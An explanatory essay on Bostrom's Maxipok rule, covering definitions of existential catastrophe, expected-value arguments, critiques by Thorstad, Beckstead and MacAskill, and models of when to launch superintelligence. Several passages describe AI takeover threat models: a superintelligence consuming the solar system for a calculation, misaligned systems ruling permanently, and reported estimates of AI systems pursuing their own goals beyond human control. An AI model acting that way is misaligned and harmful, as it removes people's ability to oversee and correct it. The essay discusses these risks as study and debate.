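# Bostrom's Maxipok rule: maximize the probability of an OK outcome

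## What the Maxipok rule says and the argument for it

Maxipok is a rule of thumb for decisions that affect humanity as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002 and restated it in 2013. Someone who follows the rule tries to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A catastrophe is existential if intelligent life that began on Earth dies out prematurely, or if it survives but permanently loses most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Under the rule, only the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe counts, not how good the future is otherwise. Similar reasoning supports strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future.

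The rule's wording barely changed between 2002 and 2013. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) wrote of an "okay outcome" and counted as okay "any outcome that avoids existential disaster". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) changed "okay" to "OK" and "disaster" to "catastrophe". The theory behind the rule changed more. The 2002 definition of existential risk covered the annihilation of intelligent life or the curtailment of its potential. The 2013 definition added that the extinction must be premature and the lost development desirable. "Premature" matters because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable whatever anyone does. If humanity dies out after realizing a reasonably large part of its potential, Bostrom counts that as an existential success. The 2013 paper also quantified the loss.

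### What counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species *Homo sapiens*. If our descendants changed so much that they no longer belonged to our species, that would not necessarily be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Permanently preventing any such change could itself be a catastrophe.

In the rule, probability means reasonable credence, which is roughly the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. In Bostrom's example, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, the cave is unsafe for the purposes of your decision, even if it is empty. Reasonable credence also reflects doubt about the risk estimates themselves. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has one chance in a billion of destroying the planet, but there is one chance in a thousand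 that the calculation contains a serious error. If the experiment would have one chance in a thousand of being fatal given such an error, the possibility of error contributes one chance in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, defined in relation to technological maturity, which means capabilities close to the feasible maximum of economic productivity and control over nature. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity, for instance because someone releases an engineered virus with a long latency and a very high mortality. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because a stable world regime permanently blocks further technological change or because civilization collapses and never recovers. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but irreversibly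 realizes only a small part of the possible value. One of Bostrom's examples is a world where machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving a rich and capable civilization with arguably nobody in it to benefit. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them, perhaps to hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom included this class for completeness, since people today can do little about it except get the initial setup right.

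Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but whether a future is a flawed realization depends partly on what is valuable. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a future and still disagree on whether it is OK.

The word "potential" also needs interpreting, and the choice affects what the rule recommends. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compared definitions in terms of extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential. Extinction alone is too narrow because it leaves out cases such as a permanent totalitarian regime. If the test is how much value the event in fact destroys, nobody living under the regime can be certain that a catastrophe has happened, since the regime might yet fall. Greaves also imagines a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but with around a 1% chance that someone overthrows it.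 If potential means the value of the best future still possible, humanity has lost little or none of it, because the best future remains possible. A follower of Maxipok would then have to accept the dictatorship as OK.

Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A catastrophe is then an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Greaves suggests 90% but adds that 50% would also be reasonable. This is awkward for a rule with only two categories, since an event that removes 70% is a catastrophe at the 50% threshold but OK at the 90% threshold. The choice of threshold matters little if almost all possible futures are either near-worthless or near one very high value (the Dichotomy assumption).

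### The limits of the rule, and the contrast with maximin

Both papers describe Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh, because there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. It applies to actions motivated by impersonal concern for humankind, so it does not settle what a parent owes a child. Bostrom argued that the rule is useful for setting priorities because altruism is scarce and people waste it on projects that feel good but achieve little. He also denied that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, since one might be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. In a footnote, he set aside states much worse than nonexistence.

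Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. An example with invented numbers separates them. Suppose humanity can spend its spare resources on celebration or on prevention:

| Action | Chance of an OK outcome | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Celebration | 80% | Extinction after some very enjoyable years |
| Prevention | 90% | Extinction after some frugal years |

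A follower of Maxipok chooses prevention, because it gives a 90% chance of an OK outcome instead of 80%. A follower of maximin chooses celebration, because extinction is possible either way and celebrating makes the years before it more pleasant.

Bostrom objects to maximin because no action removes existential risk entirely. For example, a vacuum collapse triggered long ago in a remote galaxy could reach Earth at any moment. The worst case therefore always includes extinction, so under maximin, we should do whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is coming. That implies we should all start partying, which Bostrom found tempting but implausible. The 2002 paper instead calls Maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule". Satisficing means accepting whatever is good enough, and Maxipok treats every outcome above a certain line as good enough and maximizes the chance of ending up above it.

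### The argument from expected value

The case for the rule starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because a war without survivors would also end a civilization that might otherwise last for a billion years.

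Bostrom estimated how much value humanity's future might contain. The estimate assumes that people's lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up across lives, and that it does not matter when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Someone with a person-affecting view, on which it is no loss if a possible person never exists, would reject the last assumption and therefore most of the estimated value.

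If Earth remains habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8, would then have an expected gain of 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million.

A much larger estimate allows for space settlement and for minds that run on computers. Bostrom assumed that a star can power 10^42 operations per second, that a human brain performs 10^17, and that stars last five billion years on average. Across the reachable universe, this gives at least 10^54 years of subjective experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Bostrom then supposed that this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, and that risk falls by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage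 point, or 10^-20. The product is 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives. The published text gives a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because the printed figure would still follow if the estimate had only a one in a trillion chance of being correct.

From these numbers Bostrom inferred that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk may be worth more than any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. Getting from there to Maxipok takes another step. Let p be the probability of an OK outcome, V the average value of the future if the outcome is OK, and C its average value if there is a catastrophe. The expected value of an action is then

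pV + (1 − p)C = C + p(V − C).

If the available actions differ in p but hardly at all in V or C, the action with the highest p also has the highest expected value, so Maxipok gives the right answer. The astronomical size of V makes p matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that V is beyond our influence. With p at 80% and C at zero, an action that raised V by 1% would be worth as much as one that raised p by 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom therefore concluded only that, given certain assumptions, deciding rightly simplifies to following Maxipok. Actions might change V by delaying the good future, but Bostrom had already argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that even a delay of several million years loses little value on this scale.

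### Thorstad's objection

Bostrom's calculations multiply a reduction in risk by the whole of the future, as if escaping catastrophe once were enough to secure it. But the risk recurs. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examined what follows, starting from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value v, and in each century humanity faces the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

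v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone eliminates all of this century's risk but leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity is then certain of this century's value, v, and afterwards faces the same prospect as before. The total is v + v(1 − r)/r, so the gain is v, the equivalent of one more century, whatever the level of risk. Eliminating only a fraction f of this century's risk gains fv.

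In the model, halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%. This is surprising, because one would expect prevention to be worth more in a more dangerous world. But removing a single percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher, because humanity is less likely to survive later centuries. The result is fairly robust. At a 20% risk, reducing this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.5v if the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed. If the value is constant, reducing the risk in every future century by a tenth gains only five-ninths of v.

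Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculated the number of future lives in Bostrom's earthbound scenario. The table gives these totals. Its last column shows the simple model's result for Bostrom's risk reduction of 10^-8, assuming the reduction affects only this century's risk.

| Risk per century | Expected future lives | Expected lives gained |
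|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10^16 | 100,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 10^12 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10^11 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 4 × 10^9 | 50 |

Saving fifty lives is well worth doing, but it is no reason to treat existential risk as a dominant consideration. The risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting the full billion years. Many longtermists put this century's risk about a hundred thousand times higher.

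### The time-of-perils reply

The natural reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Bostrom's 2013 paper contains a version of this reply in its discussion of subsequent ruination. Bostrom expected the remaining risk to be low once humanity safely reaches technological maturity, and perhaps extremely low if things are set up right. Self-sustaining space colonies would protect humanity from a disaster on any one planet. Fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered. A mature civilization would also be superintelligent, or have superintelligent advisers, so it could better foresee and plan against dangers.

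On one view, risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and agrees that it could rescue the argument, but only if the perilous period is short. If the period ends with this century and humanity then lasts for the rest of the billion years, the 10^-8 reduction in risk is again worth a hundred million lives. If it lasts two centuries, with a 20% risk in each, the figure is eighty million. If it lasts fifty centuries, the figure falls to about 1,800, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

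Thorstad found the usual arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive. Pessimists attribute today's high risk to powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Some expect humanity to grow wiser, but they say little about how this would reduce risk by many orders of magnitude. Space settlement would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at one in ten thousand and total existential risk at one in six. A small Mars colony probably could not stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that richer societies spend more on safety, but he treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas pessimists mostly blame technology.

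These criticisms weaken Bostrom's appeal to space colonies. They also show that the figure of 10^16 lives is less conservative than it looks, because it leaves out space settlement even though that is one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a long future. But Thorstad explicitly declined to address the argument that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. This argument is close to Bostrom's point about superintelligent foresight and is probably the most important version of the hypothesis, so the objection is incomplete without a response to it.

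A defender of Maxipok also does not need to be confident that the hypothesis is true. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires an extremely low probability that risk ever falls to essentially zero. If one gives only a 1% probability to the danger ending with this century and humanity then lasting a billion years, the 10^-8 reduction is still worth at least a million lives in expectation. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that assigning a very high or very low probability to survival for a billion years would be overconfident.

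This seems correct as a point about expected value, but the disagreement then becomes one about the credence, for which there is little direct evidence. In *David Thorstad*, a 2025 podcast interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad counted the time of perils among "the most speculative views" in effective altruism and said that such ideas lack the kind of evidence behind the movement's earlier work on poverty and health.

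### Tiny probabilities of enormous values

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) use a story to ask how small a probability can be before it should stop deciding what we do. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement because it multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket worth 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and dies that night.

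Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, one should give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. Under a timid theory, one may sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A theory that avoids both must reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Expected value theory is reckless whenever value has no upper limit, and Bostrom's assumption that the value of lives adds up sets no such limit.

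The larger of Bostrom's two calculations relies on a probability about as small as that of the devil's last ticket. A 1% credence multiplied by a risk reduction of 10^-20 gives 10^-22, and the ticket's probability is about twice that. Rejecting the calculation because the probability is so small means accepting a timid theory, and timid theories have strange consequences of their own. Under them, the best choice today can depend on events in remote regions of space and time that nobody can affect. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for this kind of ethics, but did not try to solve them.

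The worry is much weaker when the probabilities are not tiny. Bostrom reported that estimates of total existential risk this century typically fall between 10% and 20%, though they rely heavily on subjective judgment. If they are even roughly right, and governments acting together could lower the risk by a percentage point, their decision does not depend on tiny probabilities the way the devil's trades do. A single donor who can change the risk by only 10^-20 is in a much harder position.

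## Speed or safety: the rule applied to advanced AI

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Developing it sooner would bring its benefits sooner but might leave less time to make it safe, so the decision depends on how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Bostrom worked out a figure for this in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), a short paper on what humanity loses by settling space later than it could.

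The loss from delay looks enormous. Bostrom put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10^13. If each star could support 10^10 biological humans, 10^23 people could live there at a time. A century of delay would then lose 10^23 lives of a hundred years each, or more than 10^13 lives per second. If minds ran on computers powered by the stars, the figure would be about 10^29 lives per second. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible might conclude that nothing matters more than faster technological progress.

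Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay we could cause would last for years or decades. Suppose that the settled future lasts T years if there is no delay, that each year of it is equally valuable, and that p is the probability of an OK outcome. The expected value is then pT. A delay of d years that raises p by Δ changes this to (p + Δ)(T − d), which is an improvement if

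Δ(T − d) > pd.

Since the probability p of an OK outcome cannot exceed 1, a delay of d years is justified if it reduces risk by about d/T, where T is the length of the usable future in years. If T is a billion years, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of 0.01 × 10^9 years, or ten million years. The usable future is probably longer than a billion years, so Bostrom wrote "over 10 million years".

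At the same rate, a one-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by about one in a billion. This calculation, which is not in Bostrom's paper, shows only that the length of a delay hardly matters compared with its effect on risk. It is not an argument for pausing, because a pause could also raise the risk. If the pause had one chance in a thousand of becoming a permanent ban, which would be a case of permanent stagnation, it would have to lower other existential risks by about a tenth of a percentage point to offset that risk.

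The exchange rate between delay and risk also depends on the future being long. If the future is worth only about four more centuries, as in Thorstad's example with a 20% risk per century, a one-year pause would have to lower risk by roughly a quarter of a percentage point to be worthwhile.

### When speed is the safer choice

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom treated superintelligence as both a danger and a protection. He ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability, and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing that person.

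Yet Bostrom also thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it would reduce other risks. Humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. If it came before advanced nanotechnology, it could advise on policy and speed up work on defences against self-replicating machines, which would shorten the period when such machines existed without those defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. A follower of Maxipok could therefore favour developing superintelligence sooner on safety grounds.

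This argument is strongest if the risk from superintelligence is the same whenever it arrives. If more time makes it safer, there is a trade-off, which Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, modelled with two kinds of risk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities across the board.) A background risk accumulates every year until superintelligence arrives, and the launch itself carries a one-off risk. If the background risk is h per year and the launch risk at time t is P(t), the chance of getting through both is

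e^(−ht) × (1 − P(t)).

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch, 1 − P(t), by a larger fraction than h. If a successful launch ends the danger, this rule is Maxipok applied to timing, since the only aim is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome.

Suppose, for illustration, that launching advanced AI today would carry a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, that safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and that other existential risks add up to 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% a century. A follower of the rule would then wait 29 years to launch, by which time the launch risk would have fallen to about 0.9%. If research cut the risk by only 2% a year, they would launch once it had fallen to nearly 5%. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent came out as a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors who value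 their own survival should accept even greater risks.

### If only existing people count

"Astronomical Waste" also considered a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize total well-being. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from space settlement, the main harm of extinction is that each existing person loses about 40 years of life. Bostrom thought this would make existential risk very important but not dominant, since the loss is of roughly the same order as those from poverty, hunger and disease. But he also thought it unreasonable to assign less than about a 1% chance to radical life extension or a similar breakthrough within our lifetimes. Existing people might then gain an enormous amount from advanced technology if it arrives before they die. Someone who holds the person-affecting view therefore has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against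 the risk of dying of old age.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, put numbers on that choice. The paper compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, existing people have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching now would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

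(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, it would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. When waiting is possible, a much smaller risk can justify delay. In Bostrom's timing model, an existing person's expected remaining years of life if the launch happens at time t are

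(1 − e^(−mt))/m + e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t)) × 1,400,

where m is the annual death rate before the launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5%. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and the years that follow if it does. The table gives some of the optimal waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for different launch risks today and different rates at which safety research reduces them.

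| Yearly cut in launch risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when the risk is high and research makes steady but not rapid progress. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

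In Bostrom's model, the best wait is eight months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The Maxipok example above gave 29 years for the same risk and rate of progress. The answers differ because the two calculations count different losses from waiting. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of existing people die each year before the launch, and each of them loses the chance of a 1,400-year life. In the Maxipok example, each year of waiting adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and loses about a billionth of the future.

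The 2.5% figure is too high for short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The model uses 2.5% because it assumes everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whereas most people die old. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a wait of nearly eleven years instead of eight months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population would age during it and die at a rising rate. Even so, the person-affecting case for speed is weaker than the table suggests.

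Bostrom's more complicated models can lengthen or shorten the best wait. Suppose launch risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year. The simple model favours launching at once, but if people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best wait is 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. Giving priority to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not be able to wait.

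Another model separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test the real thing. He summarizes the strategy of building AGI quickly and then pausing before deployment as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and today's risk is 20%. If the arrival date is fixed, the best pause before deployment is about nine months. If the five years could be skipped, it would be best to skip them and then pause for 1.3 years, deploying the system 3.7 years before it would otherwise have been ready.

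Bostrom adds that the models alone do not support any policy, because a real pause could backfire. It might push development into secret projects or less cooperative countries. Unused computing power might build up and make progress more abrupt once the pause ended. A pause might also never end, or might need an enforcement system that drifts towards totalitarianism. A follower of Maxipok should take these last two dangers at least as seriously as someone concerned only with existing people, since either could cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone.

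### Whether the 2026 paper departs from Maxipok

The 2026 paper addresses a different question from Maxipok, which is a rule for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. The paper adopts a person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work. According to a note at the top of the online version, Bostrom had planned to cover timing from the standpoint of minimizing existential risk too, but set it aside for length and might never return to it. In the discussion that followed, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible one. The paper's conclusion is also consistent with "Astronomical Waste", which said that a person-affecting utilitarian should put more emphasis on speed.

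Maxipok and the 2026 models define failure differently. The models measure it in deaths. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, might not kill everyone, so even a 100% chance of misalignment could plausibly be tolerable on the paper's assumptions. Under Maxipok, permanent rule by such a system would probably still be an existential catastrophe, even if it let people live out long lives, because humanity would have lost most of its potential.

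The 2002 paper raised the possibility that maxipok could favour haste. The value of a future depends on what is desirable, and Bostrom noted that many people now alive would very much like to live to see that future. If "desirable" means especially desirable to them, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilization eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, since almost all of them would be dead. Bostrom left the question open, but the argument from expected value rules this reading out because it gives people equal weight whenever they live.

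Some readers took the 2026 paper as advice. Häggström (2026), in *full speed ahead*, described it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Others objected that existing people also care about their children and about humanity's survival, which a count of their own life-years leaves out. They also complained, fairly, that the paper often states its conclusions without the condition that only existing people's welfare matters. Bostrom writes, for example, that the appropriate comparison is surgery and not Russian roulette. That may be true for a person with 40 years to live, but a civilization that could last a billion years would lose little by waiting decades for a better surgeon.

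### The rule's influence on AI priorities

The clearest evidence that Bostrom's argument influenced people is Beckstead's 2013 report that a number of people in effective altruism cited it as their main justification for focusing on existential risk. Beckstead's example was Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the safety of advanced AI. Muehlhauser had written that many people, if they reflected carefully, would conclude that reducing existential risk is "the most valuable thing they can do".

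A year later, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he did not fully accept the argument. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (Karnofsky, 2014), he reported that many people had cited "Astronomical Waste" to him as evidence that reducing catastrophic risks was the best way to do good. He saw no obvious flaw in its reasoning, but he thought it irrational to let it play "an overwhelming role" in his beliefs and actions because it relied on specific, largely speculative predictions about the distant future. He also doubted that accepting it would settle what to do. He thought people who took clear opportunities to do some good had a better record of improving the far future than people who acted on uncertain theories about it.

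Although Karnofsky gave limited weight to the astronomical numbers, he accepted that most of the good his organization did might come from its effects on future generations. He wrote that this made him more interested in reducing global catastrophic risks, and that he would otherwise probably have favoured helping poor people in developing countries.

The rule's influence is harder to find in rankings of risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at about one in ten, the highest figure for any single risk in the book. His definition of existential catastrophe is close to Bostrom's, but someone who rejected Maxipok could agree with the estimate because it is a judgment about AI. Bostrom already held the rule in 2002, but he ranked superintelligence fourth that year. Maxipok makes AI the top priority only when combined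 with the belief that work on AI can reduce existential risk more than work on anything else.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has argued since 2016 that AI could pose catastrophic risks. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which sets out its current case, argues that advanced AI could plausibly transform the world, creating extreme challenges and perhaps a unique opportunity to do good. This argument is compatible with Maxipok but doesn't require it, so it is hard to tell whether the rule influenced 80,000 Hours or the organization reached a similar view independently.

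The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, grew out of Karnofsky's work at GiveWell. According to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It gives two main reasons for the urgency: many experts now think AI could transform the world within a few years, and it wants the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. Neither reason depends on how many people might live in the distant future.

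Coefficient Giving does not follow Maxipok as a whole. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, and lists malaria vaccines, housing reform and better conditions for farm animals among its achievements. A strict follower of the rule would fund these only to the extent that they reduced existential risk. Bostrom's argument more plausibly influenced the early AI grants. The organization began funding AI safety in 2015, when, according to the letter, the work felt highly speculative and very few philanthropists took the risks seriously. Concern for future generations could justify funding work on a danger that seemed remote, and Karnofsky had written the year before that this concern affected his choice of causes. Muehlhauser now works there too, and he and a colleague recently recommended a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.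 These connections make it likely that Bostrom's argument had some influence, though they don't prove that it caused the spending.

Today the case for prioritizing safety depends much less on philosophy. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, gave a series of public lectures in Toronto that November. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk of a takeover in the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for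 most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Anyone who believes this has reason to make AI safety a priority even if they care only about people now alive.

Concern for future people still affects how long it is worth waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that launching superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of killing everyone and that research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's person-affecting formula, it is best to launch immediately if 2.5% of people die each year, or to wait about four years if 0.8% do. A follower of Maxipok who put other existential risks at 0.1% a year would wait about 22 years.

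## A world government that prevents extinction but makes the future worse

Suppose that small terrorist groups acquire biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth, creating a 1% risk of extinction this century. Governments can remove the risk by forming a strong world government, but this would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, and Guive Assadi use this case against Maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). A follower of the rule would form the world government even though doing so makes the future worse in expectation, because losing 5% of the future's value is not an existential catastrophe.

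To show this, MacAskill and Assadi compare an action x with a baseline action b. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if there is no catastrophe, with subscripts showing which action is taken. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, choosing x instead of b changes expected value by

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

They call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. Let a good future be worth 100, and let the baseline be to leave the world as it is. If there are no other risks, forming the government has an impact of

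(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

If the risk of extinction were 20%, the first term would be 20 and the total +15, so forming the government would be right. The break-even risk is 5%.

A larger future increases the benefit of preventing extinction and the harm of making the future worse in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is greater. The size of the future alone therefore doesn't establish that reducing existential risk outweighs making lasting improvements to the future.

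### Beckstead's argument and Bostrom's reply

Beckstead made this point in 2013 when he distinguished actions that speed up development from actions that change its trajectory. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have later, so the invention mainly brought progress forward. But the US Constitution could easily have been different and is now hard to change. Beckstead used "trajectory change" broadly enough to include preventing an existential catastrophe, which he regarded as an extreme case.

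Beckstead agreed that our effect on the long-term future matters most, but saw no robust argument that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it. Preventing extinction would clearly be better than improving social norms enough to make the future one millionth better, but where to direct more effort also depends on how much work others are doing and how much difference more work would make. He proposed aiming to make all the path-dependent aspects of the future go as well as possible. He thought this favoured broad efforts, such as improving education, science and political systems, because people can rarely predict which small changes will last.

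Bostrom replied by email, and Beckstead published the reply with his own argument. Bostrom wrote that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it becomes "maximize expected good", a point he described as "perfect sterility". He argued that a useful principle has to draw on facts about the world. He added that many bad trajectory changes are already existential catastrophes, since permanent lock-in to a radically suboptimal state counts as one.

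Bostrom also said the concept works best if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many plausible futures lie in between, one needs "a more complicated calculation". He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilizations might converge over time on the best track.

In his reply, Bostrom also conceded that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them. He pointed out that Maxipok does not favour direct methods, such as asteroid defence, over broad ones. Beckstead responded that the size of the future alone is not enough to justify putting existential risk first unless we can be highly confident that civilizations converge.

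### Are futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Bostrom's reply relies on Dichotomy, the assumption that almost every possible future is either nearly worthless or close to one very high value. In the version that MacAskill and Assadi examine, nothing we do can produce a future outside these two clusters. If differences within each cluster are also comparatively small, almost all our influence on expected value comes from changing the probability of catastrophe.

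The world government case shows how Dichotomy would support Maxipok. A government could lower the expected value of the future by 5% either by making every future 5% worse or by creating a 5% chance that the future is worthless. If Dichotomy is true, only the second is possible. The government would then replace a 1% risk of catastrophe with a 5% risk, so a follower of Maxipok would correctly reject it.

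Bostrom's argument for Dichotomy is that good enough civilizations converge. He thinks a civilization that achieves even 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%, much as a planet's gravity pulls in an object that comes close enough. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator with power over the whole world might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them.

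An economic argument for convergence is that people's selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their moral ones. A second mansion adds less to its owner's life than the first, but helping a second person does as much good as helping the first. Future people who are very rich might therefore spend nearly everything on doing good, even if their desire to do so is weak. But some selfish wants have no natural limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. Competition can also make selfish wants limitless, since many people may each want to be the richest. And people with sincere moral aims may be wrong about what is good and fill the universe with temples to their god. So convergence is not inevitable, though these examples don't show how likely it is.

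**An upper limit on value.** Dichotomy could also be true if excellent futures are easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society with a hundred billion people alive at any time, who are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy. Few of us would trade a guarantee of that society for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that value may have an upper limit, and that a society confined to the solar system could come close to it.

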